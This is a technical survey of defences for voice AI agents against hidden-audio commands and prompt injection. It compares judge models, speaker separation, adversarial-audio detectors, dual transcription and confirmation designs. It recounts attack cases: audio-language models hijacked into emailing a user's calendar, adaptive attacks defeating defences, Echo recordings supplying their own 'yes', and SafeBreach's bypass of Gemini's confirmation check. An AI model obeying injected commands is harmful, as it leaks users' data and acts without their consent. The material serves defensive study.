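The developer of a voice agent also has to decide whether to give the judge the audio. With the audio, the judge doesn't have to rely on a transcript that may contain errors, and it might detect a second speaker. But the audio may have been altered to mislead the agent, and the same recording may well mislead a judge built on a related model. A judge from a different model family would probably be safer, because these attacks transfer poorly between families.

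A judge that reads only the user's request can't be misled by hidden sound if the text of that request comes only from the user. This is easy to ensure when someone types a request and uploads a recording, but not when the request is spoken in an open room or the speech recogniser has been tampered with.

Some systems run the agent again under different conditions instead of asking a judge for an opinion. *APEX* (2026) describes MELON, which gives the agent the same outside material but replaces the user's request with a neutral task. If the same tool call appears in both runs, the material probably caused it. AttriGuard keeps the request but weakens any instructions in the outside material. If a tool call then disappears or changes substantially, AttriGuard treats it as suspicious.

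MELON's method looks well suited to catching actions triggered by hidden sound. Chen and colleagues' recordings work across many requests, so the calendar email should appear again when the request changes. A recording tuned to one expected request would be harder to catch. Chen and colleagues didn't test MELON's method.

### The right tool with the wrong details

The simplest check covers only the agent's choice of tool. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), which concerns tampered tool descriptions, includes such a check. Its prompt tells the judge to read the tool's description, ignore the arguments for now, and approve the tool unless it is "completely unrelated to the task". This should limit false alarms. The judge might flag the email tool if the user asked only for a summary, but if the user said "email it to the team", it would have no grounds to flag the tool, even if the email was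 addressed to a stranger.

He, Zhu and colleagues distinguish between attacks that need an extra tool and attacks that change the arguments of a tool the user's task already requires. They consider the second kind harder to stop because limiting the agent's tools doesn't help. The phone attack that shared the user's location through a map app is between these two kinds.

Jia and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a user asks the agent to confirm a meeting with Alice and the agent emails Bob. Under Task Shield's instructions, the judge should score a call at zero if its arguments are inconsistent with the request. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) checks the tool and the arguments separately. It predicts which tools the agent is likely to need next and compares the proposed call with that prediction. It also looks for outside material that may have influenced the arguments,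 and removes whatever appears to have caused the problem so the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

Checking arguments is harder with speech because voice agents often get them wrong without any attack. A judge that requires an exact match will flag an email to "Jon" when the recogniser wrote "John". A sensible compromise would be to base the response on the kind of mismatch. If the address belongs to a contact whose name sounds like the one the user said, the agent has probably misheard and should ask. If the address came from the recording and matches nobody the user mentioned, the application can block the email. No one appears to have measured how many false alarms this would prevent.

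### Attackers who adapt to the check

Jia and colleagues used fixed attacks that were not designed to get around Task Shield. In *Will the User Ever Know?*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) retested it on four models. The strongest attack from the original study succeeded in 0.11 to 12.33% of attempts, depending on the model, and a newer fixed attack succeeded in 4 to 20.23%. An attack success rate of 2% on one model is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, even when the attacker has not adapted to the defence.

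He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, studied attackers who watch what the agent does and revise their commands. They averaged the success rates of the most successful attack against each of several existing defences. On one small model, Qwen3-4B, this average rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. MELON was among the defences that looked strong against fixed attacks but did much worse against adaptive ones. Part of the increase may come from the choice of cases, because they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that they had selected as vulnerable.

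The researchers argue that most of these defences look for signs of an attack in the outside material, which the attacker can reword, while the user's task stays the same. They therefore trained two models to reason at each step about whether the next action followed from that task. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time, and the average success rates were 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on the other.

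In this system the agent checks its own actions, which seems to contradict the lesson from Voxtral-Mini. The difference is probably due to training, since these models were trained on a wide range of attacks, while Voxtral-Mini was only prompted to check whether something was wrong. It would be interesting to test whether the same training works for a model that takes audio input.

He, Zhu and colleagues also found that, on Google's Gemini 2.5, adaptive attacks succeeded 6.6% of the time against AttriGuard and 29.5 to 82% of the time against other defences that had done well on fixed attacks. Their attacker knew how the defence worked and what the user's task was, and could watch the agent's responses. Someone hiding a command in a recording would usually know much less about the conversation. But an attacker could buy the same commercial product and practise on it, so results for fixed attacks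 probably overstate how well a defence would protect any widely sold voice agent.

### Why text results may not carry over to sound

No one has shown that these results carry over to voice agents. *AlignSentinel* (2026) studied a detector that checks whether instructions align with the user's, but left agents that handle more than text to future work.

In the text experiments, the user's request is known to be genuine, and the attack arrives separately through a web page, email or other tool result. A voice interface, however, may label everything the microphone picks up as the user's message. Task Shield adds the tasks in a user message to its list without checking them. If it worked from such a transcript, it would treat a bystander's "unlock the door" as one of the user's goals, and the judge would correctly find that unlocking the door served that goal.

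The text results are most relevant when the user types a request and uploads a recording. The judge can then compare a written request with a written tool call, as it would for a text agent, without receiving the hidden sound. There is no obvious reason why this comparison should be much harder. But the agent might behave differently after hearing an altered recording than after reading a malicious email, and researchers would need to measure the whole system to find out.

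### Requests that leave the judge little to work with

People often make vague requests. "Sort out Thursday for me" could justify moving a meeting, cancelling a dinner or emailing six colleagues. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) reports results for PAuth, a system that works out what a task permits and checks where the values in each call came from. With precise wording, PAuth authorised all 100 test tasks without help. With the original wording, it authorised 71 and needed the user's approval for the vague requests. Spoken requests are probably vaguer than written test tasks, so a careful voice agent might have to ask for approval more often.

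Sometimes the user lets someone else decide what the agent should do. Jia and colleagues give the example "Complete my to-do list tasks" and treat the items on the list as part of the user's request. He, Zhu and colleagues don't intend AttriGuard to prevent attacks in which the attacker can edit such a list, because the attacker can simply add an item. A spoken equivalent would be "Listen to Sam's message and do what he says." If the message isn't really from Sam, almost any action the sender requests will still follow from what the user asked.

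To catch commands wrongly attributed to the user, a judge can check whether the latest request fits the earlier conversation, but this can also flag a genuine change of subject. The problem doesn't arise if the judge only compares each action with the latest request. A developer could limit the stricter check to high-consequence actions and have the application ask the user to confirm those that follow a change of subject. Most abrupt requests, such as setting a timer, would then go through without interruption.

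The stricter test doesn't help with the first command in a session, which has no earlier conversation to compare it with, or with an injected command that fits the dialogue, such as the dinner guest's restaurant booking. A better judge wouldn't necessarily help in either case, because the action does follow from the words in the record. To detect the problem, the application would have to examine the original audio or ask the user.

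## Checking whose words they were and whether they were spoken

Audio of the restaurant booking request could show that the dinner guest made it, not the user. Audio can also show whether anyone said the words aloud, and it gives some clues about whether the speaker was talking to the agent. Researchers have built different checks for these three problems, and a check that works well for one often doesn't help with the others.

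### Separating the voices

Liu and colleagues designed Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification (CADV) to stop commands that someone plays while the user is talking. It examines the sound in three steps before the agent acts on it.

1. A separation model splits the microphone's signal into two tracks. One holds the dominant voice, which CADV takes to be the user's, and the other holds what is left. CADV continues only if the second track is loud enough, relative to the first, to count as more than silence.
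2. Another model turns each track into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the speaker's voice. Two recordings of the same person should give embeddings that point in nearly the same direction. CADV measures the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions are identical, and a value below a threshold suggests two different speakers. Faint tracks give less reliable embeddings, so the threshold varies with the relative loudness of the tracks.
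3. A speech recogniser transcribes the second track. CADV ignores laughter, interjections and very short fragments. If enough meaningful words remain, it blocks the input.

In the location-sharing attack on the phone, the first track should contain the user asking about the weather and a route, and the second a different voice giving a command.

CADV doesn't check what the agent is about to do, so a colleague saying "I'll be late on Thursday" in the background could trigger a block, even though the remark wouldn't lead to an action. A developer could add a step that compares the proposed tool call with both tracks. A call that matches only the second track would be much stronger evidence of an injected command than a second voice alone. Liu and colleagues didn't test this combination.

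CADV's reported detection accuracy is 96% at best. Across all ten types of attack sound, it reduced the average attack success rate from 49% to 14%, but the reduction varied widely by type. For one type of inaudible command, success fell from 70.55% to 2.32%, while for another it fell only from 81.55% to 33.95%. Foreign-language commands still succeeded 29% of the time.

Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. Liu and colleagues report that CADV detected more than 80% of several types of attack and did especially well on inaudible commands. Yet one inaudible type succeeded 34% of the time, which could not happen if CADV had blocked more than 80% of those attacks. The detection rates and the success rates may come from different tests. The success rates are the safer guide because they measure what the agent went on to do.

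The team also compared CADV with two defences that add instructions to the model's prompt. On Qwen3-Omni-Flash, the prompts reduced the attacks' success somewhat, and CADV reduced it further. They suggest that a prompt can only influence what the model does with the mixed sound after receiving it, whereas CADV works on the sound itself. Chen and colleagues' warning to Voxtral-Mini failed, which fits this explanation.

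CADV's main weakness is false alarms. Liu and colleagues combined ordinary requests with background noise from six places, using 200 requests for each.

| Background | Legitimate requests flagged |
|---|---|
| Public station | 0% |
| Street traffic | 0.5% |
| Bus | 1% |
| Park | 1.5% |
| Cafeteria | 14% |
| Small meeting room with several people talking | 35% |

In the meeting room, CADV would block about one in three legitimate requests. It can't distinguish a colleague's conversation from an injected command, because both are a second voice saying meaningful words. The researchers suggest asking the user in such cases, but acknowledge that frequent questions would make the agent harder to use. A living room with the television on is probably more like the cafeteria than the park.

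CADV also seems poorly suited to the meeting recording in the invented example, where several voices are normal. The hidden sound may not resemble a voice, so separating the speakers probably wouldn't isolate it.

The abstract also claims that the trial on the Doubao phone showed the defence working. But the main results from that trial cover only how often the attacks succeeded and whether volunteers noticed or understood them. They include no detection rate or false alarm rate for CADV, so the evidence for it comes from the benchmark.

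### Recognising the user's voice

CADV can detect that two voices differ, but it doesn't identify which one is the user's. Speaker verification compares a voice with a voiceprint, a stored description of the voice that the user registered earlier. It could therefore flag the dinner guest even if the guest spoke while the user was silent, when CADV would have no second voice to compare.

Liu and colleagues chose not to rely on voiceprints because many agents serve several people, or strangers who will never register, and because an attacker can imitate a registered voice. CADV is also vulnerable to imitation. If someone plays back the user's own voice or a good copy of it, the two tracks may appear to have the same speaker.

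A speaker mismatch is useful evidence when only the user should request the action, as with a payment. For a shopping list, the check would mostly flag legitimate requests, such as a partner calling out "and milk."

A match is weaker evidence, since it shows only that the sound resembles the user's voice. For example, the tampered recogniser that Krčo and colleagues studied adds its instruction when it hears the real user, so a voice check would pass just as the attack begins. The same limit applies when sound is hidden in a recording. A match would confirm that the user asked for a summary, but it would not show where the calendar email came from.

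### Looking for signs of altered sound

Chen and colleagues tested three detectors designed to catch altered recordings, whatever action the recordings cause. Such a detector could help even when the hidden command fits the conversation and a plausibility check fails.

The first two detectors give each recording a suspicion score. Two measures show how well these scores separate altered recordings from ordinary ones. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen altered recording scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The equal error rate is the share of altered recordings the detector misses when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags the same share of ordinary ones.

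One detector hides some of the audio tokens from the model and measures how much its predictions change. The idea is that altered sound is brittle, so removing pieces of it should affect the model differently from removing pieces of ordinary sound. The score is

D = KL(x ‖ m(x)) + KL(m(x) ‖ x)

where x stands for the model's predictions with all the audio and m(x) for its predictions with some of it hidden. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Adding it in both directions makes the score the same whichever set comes first.

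The AUC was 0.71 to 0.85 and the equal error rate 0.21 to 0.36, depending on how much audio the researchers hid. At the best of these settings, a developer who balanced the two error rates would miss 21% of altered recordings and flag 21% of ordinary ones. Hiding less worked better. Chen and colleagues think this is because the model is so confident about altered sound that losing some of it makes little difference.

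Another detector, WaveGuard, distorts the recording slightly, for example by filtering it or changing its sampling rate, and checks whether the model's output changes. It was originally a defence for speech recognisers, whose transcripts are easy to compare. An audio-language model can word a reply in many ways, so the researchers compared its predictions instead. The AUC was below 0.6 for all four kinds of distortion. The researchers suspect that the distortions left most of the alteration intact and that the predictions were too unstable to compare.

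The most successful detector uses the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly each part of the input contributes to each token the model generates. Hidden sound tends to shift attention from the user's request to the recording. The detector subtracts the attention on the request from the attention on the recording across the model's layers, and a simple classifier learns which patterns of difference indicate an attack.

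The detector had a precision of 0.98 (98% of the recordings it flagged were altered) and a recall, or detection rate, of 0.93. Against an attacker who knew about the detector, precision fell to 0.90 and recall to 0.69, while the attack's success rate dropped by no more than ten percentage points. An attacker can therefore weaken the pattern the detector looks for with only a modest loss of success.

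Precision depends on the share of recordings that are altered, so the test figures can't be carried over directly to a product. If half of the test recordings were altered, the false alarm rate works out to about 2% in the first test and 8% in the second.

The detector also needs the model's attention weights. Developers can read these if they run a published model, but usually not if they send audio to a commercial service. For many products, only the company that provides the model could run this check.

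### Comparing two transcripts

A developer without access to the model's internals can still send the same audio to a second recogniser. An action the agent proposes is suspect unless both transcripts support it.

The comparison comes from a method for building reliable software, in which separate teams write the same program so that a fault in one version shows up as a disagreement. Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to speech recognisers in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*. In one example, the speaker said "I wish you wouldn't", and an altered recording made the target recogniser transcribe it as "A sight for sore eyes". Google's and Amazon's recognisers both transcribed what the speaker had said.

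The system converts each transcript into a code for how the words sound, so that two spellings of the same sound don't count as a disagreement. It then scores the similarity of the transcripts from 0 to 1, and a classifier decides whether the scores look normal. With three additional recognisers, the system was 99.88% accurate on 2,400 ordinary and 2,400 altered recordings, flagging 0.04% of the ordinary ones and missing 0.21% of the altered ones. Accuracy was 98.9 to 99.7% with a single additional recogniser that transcribed speech well, but fell below 80% with Kaldi, which made too many mistakes on ordinary speech.

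These results are from an easier setting than a voice agent's. The ordinary recordings were clear readings from audiobooks, and recognisers would disagree more often about speech in a noisy kitchen. The attacks of the time also fooled only one recogniser. Zeng and colleagues had no recordings of stronger attacks, so they simulated them by making up similarity scores. A detector trained only on the original attacks caught 30 to 65% of the simulated attacks that fooled the target and two of the three additional recognisers. Training on simulated attacks raised accuracy to 97.22%, with false alarms on 3.47% of ordinary samples. Zeng and colleagues also expected the method to fail when the hidden command resembles the audible words.

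*Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising* (2021) describes a similar check that needs only one recogniser. The check adds noise to the recogniser's scores just before they become words, then compares the result with the normal transcript. The noise changes transcripts of altered recordings much more than transcripts of ordinary ones. However, a tampered recogniser might well add its instruction to both transcripts.

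Newer evidence is mixed on whether one recording can fool recognisers of different designs. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) reports tests with sound altered to cause errors in one family of recognisers. On Whisper-small, which has a different design, the altered sound raised the word error rate by only about half a percentage point or less on average, from a baseline of about 4%. The researchers left attacks made specifically for Whisper to future work. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes speech that was altered using Whisper-small and also caused errors in recognisers outside the Whisper family. People transcribed that speech with a word error rate of only 5.47%, so it remained clear to human listeners.

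Both of these 2026 studies measured how many errors the sound caused. Getting past a check that compares two recognisers' transcripts is harder than causing errors, because both recognisers would have to write the same false command. If they make different errors, the transcripts will disagree and the check will raise an alarm, but the developer won't have a reliable record of what the user said.

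None of these tests involved an agent with tools, so the comparison's possible benefit for a voice agent has to be worked out case by case. In the invented example, the calendar email would probably have no basis in either a second recogniser's transcript of the meeting or the user's request, so the application could hold it. The application would still have to distinguish the user's request from what was said in the meeting.

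An untampered second recogniser should be very effective at catching one that adds a bank transfer, because the transfer would appear in only one transcript. The two recognisers would need to come from different sources, since two copies of the same tampered model would both add the transfer. A similarity score between the full transcripts might stay high if the user had spoken for a long time before the added sentence, so it would be better to check whether the words that justify the action appear in both.

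A reversed request is harder to catch, because "Don't send the budget yet" and "do send the budget yet" differ by one short word, and even untampered recognisers often disagree about short words. In Krčo and colleagues' tests, the untampered Whisper-medium got 3.5 to 12.5% of words wrong, depending on the material. A developer could have the agent ask the user whenever recognisers disagree about a negation, an amount or a recipient, which would also catch some accidental errors.

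Krčo and colleagues tried disguising the speaker's voice before transcription, so that the tampered model would no longer recognise its target. They didn't test a second recogniser. The experiments used two target speakers and the simpler version of the attack, which replaces the whole transcript. The disguises cut the attack's success rate to 0–13%, but it was 53–99% when the attacker had prepared for them. Further training on clean speech almost completely removed the tampering from Whisper-medium. On Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, the attack still worked on 19% of one speaker's recordings and 46% of the other's after training on one of the clean datasets.

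A second transcript doesn't protect against an audible bystander, because both recognisers will transcribe the dinner guest's request for the booking. Their agreement shows that someone said the words, but a developer who took it as proof of permission would make the guest's request look safer than it did with one transcript.

### Speech meant for the agent

The agent can also mistake something the user says to another person for a command. If the user says "just pay it" to a partner while the agent is listening, the words are audible, both recognisers will agree on them, and the voice will match, so those checks won't catch the error.

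Device-directed speech detection means deciding whether someone was addressing an assistant. A wake word or button press usually marks the first command, but later commands may have neither. *A Multimodal Approach to Device-Directed Speech Detection with Large Language Models* (2024) explores a detector that gives a language model information from the sound as well as the text.

Rudovic, Dighe and colleagues (2024), in *Device-Directed Speech Detection for Follow-up Conversations Using Large Language Models*, asked whether the user's previous query would help to tell if a follow-up was meant for the voice assistant. The Apple researchers used recordings of about 1,300 people working together on tasks such as crosswords with an assistant's help. They cut these into roughly 245,000 pairs of utterances. The first in each pair was a query to the assistant, and the second was either another query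 or a remark to someone else. Remarks to other people were about four times as common as follow-up queries.

The detector, a language model with an added classifier, took only transcripts as input. Because speech recognisers make mistakes, the researchers also tried giving it eight possible transcripts of the follow-up, each with the recogniser's score for how likely it was.

The false acceptance rate is the share of remarks to other people that the detector mistakes for commands, and the false rejection rate is the share of real commands that it rejects. For a check on actions, a false rejection is a false alarm, because the check stops something the user asked for. The table shows the false acceptance rate when the detector rejects 5% or 10% of real commands.

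| What the detector reads | False acceptances at 5% false rejections | False acceptances at 10% false rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up, one transcript | 29.9% | 11.4% |
| Follow-up, eight possible transcripts | 25.6% | 8.3% |
| Previous query and follow-up, one transcript | 18.3% | 6.1% |
| Previous query and follow-up, eight possible transcripts | 16.7% | 4.8% |

With eight transcripts and 10% false rejections, adding the previous query cut false acceptances from 8.3% to 4.8%. The researchers listened to some of the remarks that the detector now rejected and found that they didn't continue the first request. But the error rate is still high for an agent that can spend money. Out of 1,000 follow-ups in the same proportions, about 200 would be real commands. The detector would accept 180 of those and about 38 of the 800 remarks to other people, so more than one in six acceptances would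 be wrong.

Training made a big difference. When Rudovic and colleagues only described the task in a prompt to Vicuna-7B, the model they had built on, it accepted 46.7% of remarks to other people and rejected 13.8% of real commands. Adding the previous query raised these error rates to 74.7% and 20.1%, although more context might be expected to help. Vicuna-7B is small and old by current standards, and newer models may well do better, but these results are still a reason to test a judge on this task before relying on it.

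This kind of detector is suited to catching speech that the agent picks up by accident. Someone who deliberately plays a command to an agent is addressing it, so even a perfect detector would accept the command. The previous query can also make a stray remark seem meant for the agent, as when a television cook says "add two onions" while the user is dictating a shopping list. Rudovic and colleagues suggest also giving the detector the assistant's replies, acoustic features and information about the speaker, which would probably help most with the cook.

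### Keeping the evidence with the words

A plain transcript contains only the words, so a judge that reads one can easily miss the results of these checks. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends permanently tagging text from a speech recogniser to show whether it came from an upload, a live stream or the system's own synthetic speech. Later components would keep the tag, and by default the agent could describe tagged material but not act on it until a separate step had verified the request.

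If that default applied to all speech, a voice agent could do nothing without further verification. It makes more sense for uploads, where the application already knows the source. The meeting recording would reach the judge with its tag, and nothing said in it could count as the user's request. For live speech, the tag would have to come from the checks on the sound. It could record that the voice didn't match, or that only one recogniser detected the words, and the judge could then treat "pay the electrician" differently depending on who seems to have said it.

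## Asking the user to confirm

If neither a judge nor a voice check can tell whether the user wanted the dinner guest's restaurant booking, the agent could ask the user, who could answer in a second. But asking protects the user only if they hear or see the real question and the answer comes from them. Both conditions have failed in home products.

### From the question to the action

The exchange sounds simple, but a program has to carry out several steps for the approval to mean anything.

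1. Hold the proposed tool call and store an exact copy of it, including the tool, every argument and an identifier.
2. Write the question from the stored copy. Ordinary program code should do this with a fixed template, because a model that a recording has misled might write a misleading question.
3. Put the question to the user.
4. Receive an answer, and check that it came from the user and refers to this question. Treat silence, a late reply or an unclear one as a refusal.
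5. Compare the call that is about to run with the stored copy, and ask again if anything has changed.
6. Run the call once, then cancel the approval so that nothing else can use it.

Suppose the user in the invented example had asked the agent to summarise the meeting and email the summary to the team. If the agent then asked, "Shall I send the email?", the user would probably say yes, and the calendar would go to a stranger. The user would have a reason to refuse if the agent instead asked, "Shall I email your calendar to an address that isn't in your contacts?"

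Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) gives an example of a well-stated question. A user asks the Gemini app to delete everything in their calendar on Saturday. Gemini finds three events, shows the details of each and asks the user to confirm before it deletes them. The user approves three particular deletions, which is safer than approving "everything on Saturday" without checking that Gemini has found the right day.

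A spoken question has to leave out more than a written one, because nobody wants to listen to a whole email before sending it. The recipient and any attachments are probably the most important details to include, since they determine who receives what information.

Matching the answer to the question (step 4) is also harder by voice. When someone presses a button in a dialog box, the program can send the box's identifier along with the answer. A spoken "yes" has no identifier, so the program has to use the timing and the words to determine whether the user is answering the agent, agreeing with a friend or reacting to the television.

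### Four ways to ask

In explicit confirmation, the agent asks a question and waits for a yes before acting. In implicit confirmation, the agent says what it is doing while it does it, as in "Emailing the summary to Priya," and the user has to object if the action is wrong. Implicit confirmation saves a turn in the conversation, but it treats silence as consent, so it depends on the user being there, paying attention and understanding the message.

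*Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) gives some evidence of how often people understand the signals from Amazon's Echo smart speakers, which run the Alexa assistant. An Echo shows a green light during a phone call, but only 27% of the 18 Echo owners surveyed knew what the light meant. An Echo also announces aloud when another device connects to it. The researchers connected one without warning while people in three households were near the speaker. Half of the people worked out what had happened, and none of them thought it was malicious. One person asked the Echo what it was connected to, and it didn't reveal the connection. These samples are small, but they suggest that an announcement is a poor safeguard against something the user isn't expecting.

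Implicit confirmation works better when the user can read the notice later and undo the action. For example, Amazon emails customers about their purchases, so someone who didn't hear an unwanted order being placed can still cancel it. But a user can't undo an email with a calendar attached unless the application waits a while before sending it.

A spoken code requires the user to say something an attacker shouldn't know. Some Alexa actions required a PIN when Esposito and colleagues did their research. A PIN should stop background talk and most recordings, but anyone within earshot can learn it, and the same PIN approves every action. The researchers also warn that an app posing as the assistant could ask for it. In their household tests, such an app captured all 41 commands people gave it. Everyone noticed the replies were slow, but only one person was worried enough to restart the speaker.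 The tests didn't measure how many people would have given the app their PIN.

The user might confirm through an independent channel, such as a button on a phone or watch, or a fingerprint reader. A recording, a television or a tampered speech recogniser can't press a button, and a dinner guest would need the user's phone to do so.

The channel has to be independent of both the agent and the sound. If the model writes the text beside the button, an attacker who has misled the model may also control what the user reads. Some agents can operate a phone, including the one on the Doubao phone that Liu and colleagues tested. On a phone like that, the operating system would have to stop the agent from pressing the button.

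### A model that asked before sending email

Chen and colleagues' attack succeeded only 59% of the time at making Voxtral-Mini email the calendar. The model's requests for confirmation before sending the email are the clearest evidence that asking can interrupt an attack.

The detailed results suggest that this figure would have been higher without the questions. By the paper's measure, the injection took hold in 89% of the trials, but the model called the email tools in only 63%. When the hidden command was to download a file, the model called the tool in 96 to 98% of trials. If it had called the email tools as often, the success rate would have been about 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.96, or 0.89. The questions may therefore have stopped about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. This estimate is rough because the email task has two steps, and the model may sometimes have failed at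 one of them without asking anything.

No users took part in these tests, and a trial in which the model stopped to ask counted as a failed attack. In a product, a user would have to answer. One who had asked only for a summary would probably be surprised by a question about emailing a calendar, but one who had asked for a summary by email might say yes without thinking.

The questions also depended on the model's own behavior, since no outside program required them. The model usually went ahead with downloading a file from an unknown source, which could do at least as much damage as a leaked calendar. The other two models with tools showed little of this caution and called the email tools in 90% and 96% of trials. A developer who wants confirmation before a particular action should therefore have the application require it instead of relying on the model to ask.

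### Background talk that sounded like consent

In 2018, an Echo in Portland, Oregon, recorded a family's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. The family learned of it when the employee called and told them to unplug their devices. Mother Jones' *An Amazon Echo Recorded a Family's Private Conversation* (2018) and DW's *Amazon's Alexa shares private conversation* both report Amazon's explanation.

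According to Amazon, something in the conversation sounded like "Alexa" and woke the speaker. The speaker then mistook more of the conversation for a request to send a message and asked, "To whom?" It heard a name from the customer's contacts in the reply. It then said the name, asked, "right?", and mistook something else in the conversation for "right".

The speaker therefore asked two questions, and the second named the recipient and explicitly asked for confirmation. The question was accurate, but the family wasn't answering it. "Right" was also a poor choice of answer, because people often say it in conversation.

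Amazon called the incident "extremely rare", which seems likely, since it took four mistakes in a row. But the mistakes weren't independent. Once the speaker had activated in the middle of a conversation, it kept picking up more words that it could misinterpret. Multiplying the probabilities of the four mistakes would therefore underestimate the risk.

The explanation comes only from Amazon, which told Mother Jones that it was "evaluating options" to make such cases even less likely. One option would be to require a less common answer. If the smart speaker had asked the family to repeat the contact's name, ordinary conversation would have been much less likely to produce the right reply at the right moment.

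### A recording that answers the question

Attackers can exploit the same weakness. Esposito and colleagues found that an Echo would obey commands played through its own loudspeaker, and that the same audio could supply the "yes" when the Echo asked for confirmation. The table shows how often these attacks succeeded on a third-generation Echo Dot when they also used a second flaw that made the device recognise the commands more reliably.

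| Action | Attempts that succeeded | Did the Echo ask for confirmation? |
|---|---|---|
| Turning off lights | 14 of 15 | Sometimes |
| Calling a phone number | 11 of 15 | Yes |
| Buying something on Amazon | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| Changing a linked calendar | 8 of 9 | Sometimes, but not when moving an event |

Misheard phone numbers caused the four failed calls, so the confirmation question doesn't seem to have stopped any of them. In one of the purchases, the Echo misunderstood which product the researchers wanted, and they bought the wrong one. A careful customer would have said no when asked to confirm, but the recording played "yes" regardless of the question.

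The application could strengthen a spoken question without a second device by picking a word at random and asking the user to say it, as in "To send this, say *marble*." If it chose from 1,000 words, a recording with a fixed answer would be right about once in 1,000 attempts, and stray conversation would rarely match either. Ordinary program code should make the comparison, since a misled model might accept the wrong word. This wouldn't stop anyone who could hear the question and answer it live, such as another person in the room.

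A practical weakness of the attack is that people can hear it. In the household tests, everyone in the same room as the Echo heard the command and the reply, but nobody two or more rooms away heard either. A spoken question therefore gives some protection while the user is nearby and almost none when they are out. Even an application that treats silence as a refusal has to be sure that any reply comes from the user. Amazon didn't use Alexa's voice profiles to restrict who could approve an action.

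Esposito and colleagues reported the flaws to Amazon in January 2021, and Amazon rated them medium severity. The fixes were still pending that November, with a target of December. The University of Calgary's *Alexa vs. Alexa*, a secondhand summary, reports that Amazon later made the Echo resistant to commands played through a radio station. That would close one route, but the microphone could still pick up other sound in the room. Amazon has since rebuilt Alexa around language models, so the success rates in the table come from an older product. The underlying problem remains for any agent that accepts a spoken "yes" from whatever its microphone picks up.

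### How Gemini checked a "yes"

Nassi, Cohen and Yair studied attacks on Gemini that arrived through emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. Some of these attacks left an instruction in the conversation that took effect when the user later said something harmless, such as "thanks". After the researchers reported this, Google added protections meant to make a spoken approval harder to fake.

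*Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) reports a test of the new protections by Yair, a researcher at the security company SafeBreach. This time, the injected commands arrived as messages that Gemini's voice assistant read out to the user. Yair tried to make Gemini open a connected window whenever the user replied "yes" or "thanks", and it refused every time.

Yair then looked for cases in which Gemini would open the window. It did so if the user asked outright, or if Gemini asked, "Do you want to open the window?" and the user said yes. He concluded that a check was probably comparing the user's latest reply with Gemini's latest output to see whether a "yes" made sense as permission for the action. As The Hacker News points out, he inferred this from testing the product from the outside.

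If the inference is right, the check is a small test of whether the confirmation is plausible. It corrects a real weakness, because a "yes" with no matching question no longer authorises anything. It wouldn't have helped the family in Portland, though, since their speaker did ask a matching question.

SafeBreach got past the check by making it read a different question from the one the user heard. The user thought they were answering a harmless question, but the record showed a request for permission and a clear yes.

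In SafeBreach's demonstrations, this opened windows and started a video call. It also made Gemini save a false fact about the user to its long-term memory and schedule a daily task to read the user's recent messages. Those last two actions hadn't worked with the earlier, delayed commands, and SafeBreach suspects that Google guarded them more strictly. An attacker gains more by faking evidence of consent when a system relies on it more heavily. SafeBreach gives no success rates, so the demonstrations show what was possible but not how reliably it worked.

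Voice made the attack easier. Gemini turns on the microphone and waits after it asks a question, so an attacker who controls what Gemini says can prompt the user to reply. SafeBreach also notes that people often use the assistant while driving, when they can't look at the screen to see what they are agreeing to.

SafeBreach reported the problem to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier, a model that looks for malicious instructions in material such as messages, had mitigated the attacks. SafeBreach published the research on 3 June 2026. The Hacker News reports that Google made the fix on its own servers, so users didn't have to update anything, and that there is no evidence that anyone used the attack outside the research.

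Google has described its defences only in outline. Its June 2025 post, published before SafeBreach's report, lists user confirmation as one of five layers. The other four are classifiers that look for malicious instructions, reminders to the model to stick to the user's task, the removal of suspicious links, and notices that tell users when Google has blocked something. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) adds that confirmation is one of Google's "deterministic" defences, meaning that fixed rules control it. A central policy engine applies these rules, and Google can change them faster than it can retrain a model.

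Putting the rules outside the model is sensible given Voxtral-Mini's uneven caution. But neither post describes the comparison that SafeBreach inferred, or explains how Google links a "yes" to a particular question. Google's confirmed fix should keep more hostile messages away from the model. If one still gets through, its effect will depend on whether the check now works from what the user heard. SafeBreach recommends that developers track every channel through which an assistant communicates, including output that the user never notices.

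### Tying the approval to one action

The user has to hear exactly what will run. Gemini's check failed here because the question in its record wasn't the one the user heard. The easiest way to prevent this is to have code write a single question from the stored tool call, deliver it to the user, and store it as the only question an answer can refer to.

The confirmation question must also be one that the suspect audio cannot answer. The Echo failed on this point in 2018 and again in the 2022 research, even though it stated the recipient or the purchase correctly. A tampered recogniser raises a similar problem, because the user's answer passes through it. The meaning-reversing version from Krčo and colleagues could turn a refusal such as "Don't send it" into its opposite. Refusing by pressing a button avoids the recogniser.

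Finally, each approval should cover one action. If a user approves reading the calendar, that shouldn't also permit emailing it, even when the agent presents both as parts of the same task. In SafeBreach's daily task, one "yes" allowed Gemini to read the user's messages every evening from then on. When an agent asks to approve a recurring action, it should at least say how often the action will happen and when it will end.

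European payment law already has a rule along these lines. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, and the technical standards in Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389, a bank generally has to do the following when someone makes a payment online:

- Make the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- Produce an authentication code that is specific to that amount and that payee.
- Accept the code only for the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
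- Treat the code as invalid if either of them changes.

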